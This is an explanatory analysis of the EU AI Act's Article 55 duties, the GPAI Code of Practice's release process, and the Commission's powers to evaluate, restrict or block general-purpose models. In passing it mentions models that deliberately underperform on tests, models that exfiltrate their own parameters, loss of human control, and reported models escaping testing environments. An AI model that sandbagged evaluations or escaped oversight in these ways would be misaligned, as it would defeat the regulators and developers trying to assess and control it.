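# Testing Duties Without a Deployment Gate: Is Article 55 of the EU AI Act Meaningful Safety Regulation?

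## What does Article 55 require, and what would a deployment gate be?

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to test the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers do not need permission to release a model, and no model has to reach a set score. Whether these duties are meaningful safety regulation depends on what they require of a company and what a stricter rule would add.

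The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules apply to AI systems, meaning finished applications, which it sorts into classes ranging from banned practices to uses with no obligations. Chapter V covers the general-purpose models on which such applications can be built. The European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different products. The model's provider is the company or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, whether for payment or free.

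That definition contains no number, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, supplied one in July 2025. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. One exception is a model that only transcribes speech, which does not count even if its training took 10^24 operations, because it performs one narrow task. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces Chapter V, through its AI Office, and it has announced that it will base enforcement on the guidelines.

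### The systemic-risk class

Article 55 applies to a much smaller group, general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on those models. It may harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

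Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model can enter the class in two ways. The first is by having "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. The second is by designation. The Commission may designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access.

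Lawmakers chose computation because it was the best measure available early. *Recital 111*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says that the full range of a model's abilities may become clearer only after release. The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026.

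That figure measures the size of a training effort and is not a safety limit. The provider of a model that crosses it takes on duties, but crossing it does not make the model unlawful. Adding safeguards does not take a model out of the class, because in the European Commission's view they reduce the systemic risk but do not remove it. To leave the class, a provider has to show that the model would pose no systemic risk even without safeguards.

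The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out three dates. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A release with a new name may also fall under the 2027 deadline, because the Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the long first phase of training) as one model.

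### The four duties

*Article 53*, again in the European Commission's text, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that the authorities can request, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation must cover the testing process and the results of evaluations. Open-source providers are exempt from part of this unless their model is in the systemic-risk class. Article 55(1) adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. The wording below follows the text of *Article 55* reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk.

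Point (a), the testing duty, requires providers to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Providers must document that testing and use it to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The article does not specify a protocol or list dangerous abilities to test for, and it does not require a tester from outside the company. Point (a) also attaches no consequence to a bad result. A provider who tests thoroughly, finds something alarming and documents it has arguably done what point (a) requires, and any obligation to act on the finding has to come from point (b).

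Point (b) is the broadest of the four. It requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including the sources of those risks, whether they arise from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. It does not set a level to which a risk must fall, or say what a provider should do if it cannot reduce a risk far enough. Two providers could therefore leave very different amounts of risk in place and both claim to have mitigated it.

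It is also unclear when this duty begins. Point (b) mentions development, but Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The European Commission says the duties for systemic-risk models apply once a model meets the condition for that class, which can happen during training. It also counts a company's internal use of its own model as placing it on the market in some cases, at least where that use is essential to a service for others in the EU or affects people's rights there.

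Under point (c), providers must track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents", along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must report "without undue delay", but the Act sets no deadline in days. Its definition of a serious incident covers only AI systems. It lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission applies the same list to models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including exfiltration of a model's parameters by an intruder or by the model itself. On this reading, providers need not report a near miss to the AI Office if it harms nobody and breaches no security. An incident report can improve later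 decisions, but it comes too late to affect the release that led to the incident.

Point (d) requires providers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not specify which attackers this protection must withstand. Measures that would stop an ordinary criminal might do little against a state intelligence service.

Article 55 sets out what a provider must address but not how thoroughly. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the Act "relatively vague" on how providers should carry out the requirements. That seems fair, but protocols written into a 2024 statute would have aged badly, and "state of the art" at least rises as testing methods improve. Until someone else specifies the details, though, providers must rely on their own judgement.

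### Notifying the Commission is not asking permission

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Companies have to reserve computing capacity well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before a large pre-training run starts. The notice can look like an application, but it may arrive long before there is a finished model to judge.

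The provider must send information showing that the condition is met. Article 52 does not require test results, a safety argument or a waiting period, and the provider can continue without a reply.

The Commission makes one kind of decision at this stage. A provider may argue, with its notification, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it. The Article 55 duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties no longer apply to that model; otherwise, the model stays in the systemic-risk class. Either way, the decision does not determine whether the model may go on sale.

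If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission may still designate the model if it learns of it by other means. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date. This system resembles a register more than a licence. The register would also not track every release if all versions from one pre-training run count as the same model. A provider could then release a much more capable successor from that run without a new notification.

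### Three ways to show compliance, and the status of the Code

Under Article 55(2), providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they have met the four duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once such a standard exists, they can comply with it instead. Providers who do neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Article 55(2) does not make that assessment a condition of release.

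Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies may choose to sign. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments and supplies much of the detail that Article 55 lacks. For instance, it exempts a model from its cybersecurity requirements if the model is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download. Signatories still decide for themselves whether to release a model.

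CSET wrote in July 2025 that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume that adherence demonstrates compliance. The phrase has a settled meaning in EU product law. A manufacturer that follows the relevant standard is presumed to comply, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

Article 55(2) grants a "presumption of conformity" only to providers that comply with harmonised standards, and only "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". Signatories of the Code do not get this presumption. The provision for codes is weaker, saying only that providers "may rely on" them to demonstrate compliance. The Code's opening objectives, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, also state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

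The EU removed any remaining doubt when it amended the Act in July 2026. A recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and states that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". CSET had expected the Commission to adopt the Code through an implementing act, a formal legal measure. The amendment removed that power, and the Commission now only has to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. Recitals explain a law and do not create duties, but this one is consistent with the operative text of Articles 51, 52 and 55, which the amendment did not change.

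CSET's claim about the practical benefits of signing the Code is better supported. The Commission has assessed the Code as adequate, so a signatory does not have to devise its own method of compliance and persuade the Commission to accept it. The Commission also promised that, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything in the Code as acting in good faith. But it can still find that a company that follows the Code has broken Article 55.

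### What a gate would consist of

A deployment gate is a rule that forbids a developer to release a model until some other authority has approved it. People who call for one, or who complain that the EU lacks one, often have several things in mind at once. It helps to take them apart:

- an outside decision: someone other than the developer decides whether the model may be released;
- a prior decision: the decision comes before release;
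- a fixed standard: the decision-maker applies a standard that someone outside the company set in advance.

In practice, regulation can have some of these features without the others. A regulator that can order a product off the shelves after an accident makes an outside decision, but not a prior one. An official who must approve each product beforehand, but may use any reasoning he likes, makes a prior outside decision without a fixed standard. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems for use in employment or policing, must before sale put them through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. Where the provider may carry out that check itself, the decision is prior and follows a fixed, though fairly broad, standard, but no outside body makes it.

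The Act does contain a full gate for some high-risk systems, which need a third-party assessment. The 2026 amendment makes the AI Office responsible for this assessment when the same company or group built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. Before it goes on the market, the system must be shown to meet the Act's requirements and be eligible for sale. The Commission must assign the work to notified bodies, which are officially designated testing organisations, and the provider pays. This gate is not yet in operation because the high-risk rules apply only from December 2027. Oddly, a company that builds an emotion-recognition system on its own model could need an outside body's approval for the system but not for the far more general model underneath.

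The text of Article 55 contains very little of the three features of a gate. It doesn't require a decision by anyone outside the provider. Every duty in the first paragraph falls on the provider, and the Commission appears there only as the recipient of incident reports, through its AI Office. The Commission's powers to act against a provider come from other articles. Article 55 also doesn't require anyone, including the provider, to reach a recorded verdict before the model is released. Some of the work can still fall due before release, because point (b) covers the risks of development and, on the Commission's reading, the duties can begin during training.

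"State of the art" and "adequate" are standards of a sort, and a court could apply them afterwards to a provider who had plainly done too little. But a provider cannot determine from them in advance which result would rule out a release. A fixed standard is the feature of a deployment gate that could be introduced without changing Article 55. If the European standards bodies wrote thresholds into a harmonised standard, providers who wanted the presumption of conformity would have to meet them, although a provider could still decline the standard and argue that it complies by other means.

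## Who decides that a model is safe enough to release?

A company that follows the Code decides for itself whether its model is safe enough to release. Unlike Article 55, the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires that decision before the model goes on sale. Signatories promise to judge whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable, using criteria they have written down beforehand, and to hold the model back if they are unacceptable. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments, of which the first four and the seventh govern a release.

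The European Commission notes that the Code imposes no obligations of its own, so these promises are not law in themselves. A signatory that released a model after judging its risks unacceptable would break the Code, but the Commission would still have to establish a breach of Article 55. Any written record of that judgment would presumably make it hard for the company to defend itself.

### The Framework

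Each signatory first writes a Framework, its standing document on how it assesses and reduces systemic risk. The Framework must contain the acceptance criteria, the reasons for them, and an outline of the safeguards required at each risk tier. It must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far, which gives the AI Office some warning.

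The company also has to state when during a model's life it will run quick tests. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggests running them at every doubling of effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods), before new teams get access to the model, and before it gets new tools.

The company must also describe whether, and by what process, input from external actors, including governments, influences its decision to go ahead. It can satisfy this requirement by writing that no government has any influence.

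The company must have "confirmed" its Framework at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. The Code's glossary defines a confirmed document as one that has "received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures", and those procedures are the company's own.

### From the risks to a verdict

A signatory must complete a full assessment at least once before release, although it need not repeat earlier work that still holds. The assessment begins with identifying the risks. Every signatory has to consider four:

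- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on a long list of examples that includes damage to critical infrastructure and concentration of power. It writes scenarios of how each risk it identifies might lead to harm.

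Next, the company analyses each risk. It gathers outside information such as research literature and records of past incidents, tests the model, works out how the scenarios might unfold, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The rules for testing are fairly demanding. Testers must draw out as much of the model's ability as the attackers in the scenario could, and must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. The resulting estimate can be much less precise than the testing behind it, since the Code allows a single word such as "moderate".

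The company then compares its findings with its acceptance criteria, which Measure 4.1 governs. For each risk, it must define "appropriate" risk tiers that meet these conditions:

- each tier describes a level of model capability, to which the company may add the model's behavioural tendencies, risk estimates or other suitable metrics;
- the tiers are measurable;
- the model has not yet reached at least one of them.

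For a risk outside the compulsory four, the company may use another criterion if tiers are unsuitable. Either way, it must describe how it will use its criteria to judge each risk and the overall risk, and justify why this ensures that the risks are acceptable. It must also include a safety margin that accounts for improvements in the model after the tests, abilities the tests failed to reveal, and safeguards that users bypass.

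Measure 4.1 gives no number for any of this. By the time the drafters published the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in March 2025, they had told readers not to expect key performance indicators in the final version and had tightened the reporting commitments instead. The glossary does not define "acceptable" either. It defines acceptance criteria circularly, as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable.

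Gil Gasiola (2025), in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, a commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog, describes them as the providers' "own pre-determined acceptance criteria". Even that was an advance, since in July 2025 CSET cited assessments in which almost no frontier company had defined an acceptable level of risk. But a company can still change its thresholds shortly before a release, because Measure 1.3 lets it update its Framework as long as it logs how and why, and sets no minimum interval between an update and a release. CSET therefore goes too far in arguing that fixing thresholds beforehand prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance when a release is near.

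A company may still release a model that reaches a tier if suitable safeguards are in place. In METR's template, for example, a model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The company must then have security that would keep most malicious attackers from stealing the model's parameters, and must check the identity of users who want its advanced cyber abilities. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe this tier or these safeguards, and that the safeguards may not be sufficient.

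Under Measure 4.2, signatories will proceed only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". The signatory makes that determination. Measure 4.2 doesn't state this directly, but it refers back to Measure 4.1, under which the signatory applies the criteria. The rule covers developing and using a model as well as making it available, so in that respect it reaches further than a deployment gate would. On paper, a finding that the risks are unacceptable could halt a training run.

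If the risks are not acceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will not be, it must take appropriate measures before going further. These include withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model where necessary. The company also adds safeguards, then identifies, analyses and judges the risks again. The Code does not limit the number of rounds, so a company can keep adding safeguards until the model passes, or shelve it.

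### Who takes the decision inside the company

Commitment 8 covers responsibility for systemic risk within the provider. A company can meet the commitment's main requirement, Measure 8.1, by adopting the following structure. A board committee or an independent body oversees the whole process. Senior executives "own" the risks, and the Code gives the heads of research and product as examples. Another executive, who must not be responsible for research or product development, supports and monitors the work. An internal auditor or someone similar reports to the board on whether this work is adequate.

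The same person can therefore be responsible for both managing a model's risks and getting it released. The monitoring executive is meant to balance this, but Measure 8.1 does not give that executive a veto or specify who must sign off a release. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Measure 8.1 is the part of the commitment that most needs clarification.

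### What the AI Office receives, and when

The AI Office receives two main documents, the Framework and the Model Report. In the Model Report, the company justifies its decision to release a particular model.

| Document | When the company must have it ready | When the AI Office gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release | Within five business days of the company confirming it |
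| Model Report | Before release | By the time of release |
| Model Report, if the company uses the permitted delay | An interim report first | Interim report without delay; full report up to 15 business days late |
| Updated Model Report | After material changes, and normally every six months for the company's most capable models | Within five business days of the company confirming it |

The AI Office will already have an established signatory's Framework when a new model approaches release. If a new signatory confirmed its Framework at the last permitted moment and then took all five business days to submit it, the AI Office would have about a week to read it before release. The AI Office may have no time to read the Model Report before release, because the company can submit it that same day.

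In the Model Report, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must describe how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. It must also supply all the test results that bear on systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It may redact the report only where national security law requires. But companies publish summaries for the public only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, a limit that CSET criticised for weakening outside scrutiny.

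Under the permitted delay, an interim report must include the company's reasons for proceeding and any developments that materially change the wider risk landscape, but not the test results. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks while the AI Office has the company's argument without the evidence behind it. A company may use the delay only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. An outside authority does make that judgement, but it concerns late paperwork and has no bearing on whether the model can go on sale.

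The AI Office can ask for more samples from the tests, but the chapter includes no step in which it accepts or rejects a Model Report, and the company does not have to wait for a response.

How quickly the AI Office can react also depends on its staff. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and change how it recruits technical experts.

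### An invented release decision

An invented case shows how much depends on the company's own criteria. Suppose that a provider tests a new model on a fixed set of cyberattack tasks, and the model succeeds on 52% of them. The provider's Framework prescribes a safety margin of 10 percentage points, which the provider adds to the score because the tests may have missed something:

52 + 10 = 62

The Framework also sets a limit. If the total is above the limit, the provider may not release the model with its existing safeguards.

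With a limit of 60%, the model fails, because 62 is more than 60. The provider has to hold it back, strengthen the safeguards and assess it again. With a limit of 70%, the same model, tested on the same tasks with the same margin, passes and can go on sale that day. The model could also have passed under the 60% limit if the provider had chosen a margin of 5 points, since 57 is below 60.

The formal conditions in Measure 4.1 do not rule out the looser limit. Both limits describe a measurable level of capability. The measure also requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, which demands more of the stricter provider. With the margin included, that provider's model has already reached the 60% tier, so the provider must define a higher one, while the 70% tier already meets the condition.

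The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more advanced. A provider with a limit of 70% would need to explain why a model just below that level does not give attackers significant help. It might show, for instance, that a real attack depends on tasks the model still fails. METR's template contains the start of such an argument, because it ties its cyber tier to the point at which a model could carry out damaging attacks as cheaply as human experts.

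Having to write this down puts some pressure on the provider. The AI Office reads the unredacted Framework and can compare it with those of other signatories. If every competitor used 60%, a provider with a different limit would have to explain why. A limit of 95% with no argument behind it would be very hard to defend, and the provider's own lawyers would probably object before the AI Office did.

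But the duty to justify does not pick 60% over 70%. Competent experts could defend either number, and the Code offers no method for choosing between them. Nor does anyone outside the company have to find the justification convincing before the release. Comparison with competitors also has a weakness, because the glossary defines best practice as what providers of such models accept as best. If they all moved to 70%, a provider could point to the others. The Code does push against this to some extent by requiring a "state-of-the-art" Framework, which it defines as going beyond best practice, but it does not translate that into a limit. (Whether a score of 52% is itself reliable is a separate problem.)

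### Models similar to one already on the market

The Code sets lighter requirements for a model that is no more dangerous than an existing one. Appendix 2 calls this a "similarly safe or safer" model. The provider makes the comparison separately for each risk.

The comparison needs a safe reference model. This can be a model that went on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025, or one that has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. There must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The provider must also know the reference model well. Under the Code, a provider is presumed to know its own models well enough, but it can also use a competitor's model if it has everything a full assessment would need, including the parameters.

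The new model qualifies if the provider meets all of these tests:

- it foresees no materially different way in which the harm could occur;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks for that risk, apart from small increases that add no material risk;
- it knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The provider then does not need outside evaluators for that risk before or after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates. It still has to file a Model Report justifying the comparison.

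This provision sensibly reduces the work for a smaller or cheaper version of a model that has already been through the whole process, but it should be of little use for a new flagship that outperforms all earlier models. Its weak point is that a model from before July 2025 can serve as the benchmark for safety without having gone through the Code's assessment, provided nothing else gives reasonable grounds for concern. If a reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. Appendix 2 does not require the provider to withdraw the newer model in the meantime.

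### Who signed, and who did not

In September 2026, the European Commission's official page for the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter probably affects a minority of the listed companies, since its drafters assumed that Article 55 would cover about 5 to 15 providers worldwide. The Commission states that signatories may withdraw at any time.

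Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed the Code. It announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it was still missing from the list of signatories in September 2026. Article 55 still applies to any systemic-risk model it releases, so Meta has to demonstrate compliance by other means. The Commission expects companies that have not signed to report their measures and explain how these satisfy the Act. It suggests a gap analysis, with the Code as the benchmark for the company's own measures. It also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

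Meta has not made the promise in Measure 4.2 to hold a model back when its risks are unacceptable. It must still mitigate risks, but it can release a model before the Commission has judged its methods.

This became a practical matter on 12 October 2026, when Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model up to then. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had not said whether it would publish the model's parameters, and wrote that this would determine the company's obligations under the AI Act. But publishing them would change very little for a model in the systemic-risk class, because the open-source exemption does not cover such models, as Constantin (2026) had pointed out a month earlier in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

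Publishing the parameters would matter more for the risk assessment. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall parameters that thousands of people have already copied. Several of the remedies in Measure 4.2 would then be useless, so the company would have to judge the risks correctly before release.

### A gate with the provider as its keeper

The Code does contain a gate. Before release, a company must decide whether its model meets a standard set in advance, and it must not release a model that fails. But the company writes that standard itself, and nobody outside the company makes the decision. The Code still improves on Article 55 alone, because each release produces a written decision, with reasons, that the Commission can later examine.

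OpenAI used such a gate for its model Astra. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices align with the Code and with a Californian law on frontier AI. Those practices were still based on its own Preparedness Framework, which defines dangerous levels of capability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

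OpenAI had written the threshold, assessed the model against it and decided which stronger safeguards a release would require. It was also revising the policy itself, as Constantin (2026) had reported two weeks earlier in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI placed its own model in the most serious category, so the episode does not suggest that it ignored bad news. But that classification led to more safeguards rather than a refusal to release the model, and OpenAI judged which safeguards would be enough.

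The AI Office can try to influence such judgements before a release. It chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which exists to make companies apply the Code consistently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that signatories and the AI Office met on 17 July 2026 and discussed how to implement specific measures in the safety chapter. Such discussions could bring the companies' criteria closer together, but they do not give the AI Office a formal role in deciding those criteria.

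Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces against. Providers decide what "safe" means, which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena argues that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The claim about disclosure is too strong for companies that have signed the Code. They must explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed, and must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment in case the AI Office asks. The objection about definitions is harder to answer, because the AI Office can read exactly why a provider chose a limit of 70% and still have no official figure to compare it with.

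## Can the Commission stop a release?

The Commission can require a company to withdraw a model that is already on the EU market. It is much less clear that the Commission can stop a company from releasing a model there in the first place. The AI Act does not explicitly grant that power. The closest provision is in a procedural regulation that the Commission adopted in July 2026, and a company could contest the regulation's legal basis.

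The main powers are in Articles 90 to 93 and 101 of the Act. Only the Commission may use them against providers of general-purpose models, although national authorities can ask it to step in. The table follows the Act's wording.

| Power | Trigger | Who must show what | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific-panel alert (Article 90) | The panel has reason to suspect a concrete risk at Union level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | The panel gives facts and reasons | None in itself, but the Commission may then use its other powers |
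| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance | The Commission states its purpose and legal basis; the provider must answer correctly and completely | Fine |
| Evaluation with access to the model (Article 92) | The provider's information was insufficient, or the Commission is investigating systemic risks | The Commission gives reasons but need not show a breach | Fine |
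| Mitigation measures (Article 93(1)(b)) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk | The Commission must support that concern with the evaluation | Fine |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93(1)(c)) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | The Commission must justify the measure | Fine |
| Binding commitments (Article 93(3)) | The provider offers them in a dialogue with the AI Office | The provider must persuade the Commission that they address the risk | Article 101 lists no specific fine, but the Commission may reopen proceedings |
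| Fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the Act or refused a request | The Commission must show intention or negligence | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can request the documents that a provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55 simply to check them, without suspecting a problem, so in principle it could write to every company in the class on the day of each release. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can also alert the Commission to concerns, and companies that build products on a model can file a reasoned complaint.

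The Commission can evaluate a model itself instead of relying on the provider's test results. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request every level of access that the provider's own employees have, which can include the model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot see which tests the evaluators run. If the Commission uses outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider may object to the choice.

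Article 93(1)(c), which lets the Commission request a withdrawal or recall, mentions neither an evaluation nor a level of concern. Read literally, it lets the Commission request a recall on weaker evidence than it needs to request a new safeguard. A court would probably not accept that, since it is hard to show that a recall is "necessary and appropriate" without good evidence of a problem. The provider also need not have broken the Act, so a company that had done everything Article 55 requires could still have to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous.

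The Act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. A fine is the most it can do under these articles, because it cannot switch off a model itself.

### Article 93 leaves out Article 55

Under Article 93(1)(a), the Commission may request measures "to comply with the obligations set out in Articles 53 and 54", but the provision does not mention Article 55. Article 53 contains the documentation and copyright duties of all providers, and Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The European Commission's *Article 93* page, which follows the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, has the same wording. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the 2026 amendment did not change this wording.

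The omission is easy to overlook. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, describes a power to make providers comply with their obligations but does not mention the limit.

It matters most when a provider has done its work badly but nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. If a company ran shallow tests and protected its parameters poorly, the Commission cannot use point (a) to tell it to test again or improve its security. The Commission can fine the company, because Article 101 covers breaches of any relevant provision, including Article 55. Or it can evaluate the model itself and request mitigation under point (b) if the results are worrying enough.

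Point (b) leaves the Commission to produce evidence of danger that the company should have produced. That seems backwards for a testing duty, though the drafters may have seen point (b) as the natural partner of Article 55 because both deal with systemic risk. The threat of a fine partly makes up for this problem, since a company that pays and changes nothing is still in breach and presumably risks another fine.

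### Three per cent or one?

Article 101 sets one maximum fine, 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breaching the Act, refusing information or access, and giving false information. The Act does not support Christoph's lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access. Those figures probably come from Article 99(5), which applies to false information given to national authorities and notified bodies. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, so a 1% ceiling would lower its maximum fine by more than €6 billion.

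In The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin said that refusing an information request, misleading the Commission or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". On this reading, which is the better one, the Commission does not also have to prove that the model is unsafe or that the provider broke Article 55.

The fine of up to 1% does now apply when a company gives the AI Office false information about an AI system, such as a chatbot, that it builds on its own model. The 2026 amendment gave the office separate powers over such systems. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

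In other respects, the AI Office has stronger powers over these systems than over the models underneath them. It can inspect a company's premises and impose daily penalties until the company complies. For the models, Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting amounts, but the sentence that grants the power covers only fines, and the article sets no maximum daily penalty.

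For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine for refusing access to a model is:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

The daily penalty for refusing an inspection of its chatbot could reach 5% of average daily turnover:

5% × (€20 billion ÷ 365) ≈ €2.7 million per day

The first sum is much larger, but the Act provides no clear way to increase it while the refusal continues. A company that wants to keep evaluators out could treat it as a known cost. The AI Office also cannot simply use its powers over the chatbot instead, because those powers enforce the rules for AI systems, not Article 55.

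### Before a model reaches the market

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation mentions evaluation before release or requires a company to delay a release until the Commission has evaluated the model. The Next Web overstated the law in August 2026 when it wrote that the Commission can "demand to evaluate models before regional release" and that American companies now face a European demand for "pre-release review".

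Whether the Commission may evaluate an unreleased model depends on how one reads the Act. Article 2(8) excludes pre-market work, and the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act also defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so on a strict reading, a company with an unreleased model is not yet its provider, and the Commission has nobody to send a request to.

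In the Commission's view, however, the Article 55 duties can begin during training. It would be strange for a company to have duties at that stage that nobody could check. Only the Court of Justice can settle the matter, and incidents at AI companies have made it more pressing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that an EU investigation had raised the question whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

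The Commission has a stronger case for evaluating a model before release in two situations. It treats all versions from one large pre-training run as a single model, so if an early version is already on the market, the Commission could argue that it may evaluate the next one before launch. It also counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, which would let it evaluate the model before any customer had it. In both situations, the company could still launch during the evaluation.

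### An emergency order

The implementing regulation contains something closer to a veto. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A companion regulation on proceedings over AI systems was still a draft in November, when the institute published its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

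Article 5(3) of the regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It needs two things:

- urgency, because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects;
- a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that on a first look the evidence points to a breach of the Act.

The measures may include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". This could mean blocking a launch or only stopping further supply of a model that is already out, because "making available" in the Act covers every commercial supply of a model in the EU, while "placing on the market" covers only the first.

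The Commission's emergency power also requires an infringement. If the Act does not yet apply to an unreleased model, its developer can hardly have infringed Article 55 with it. The Commission could therefore use this power to block a first release only after establishing that the duties begin before release.

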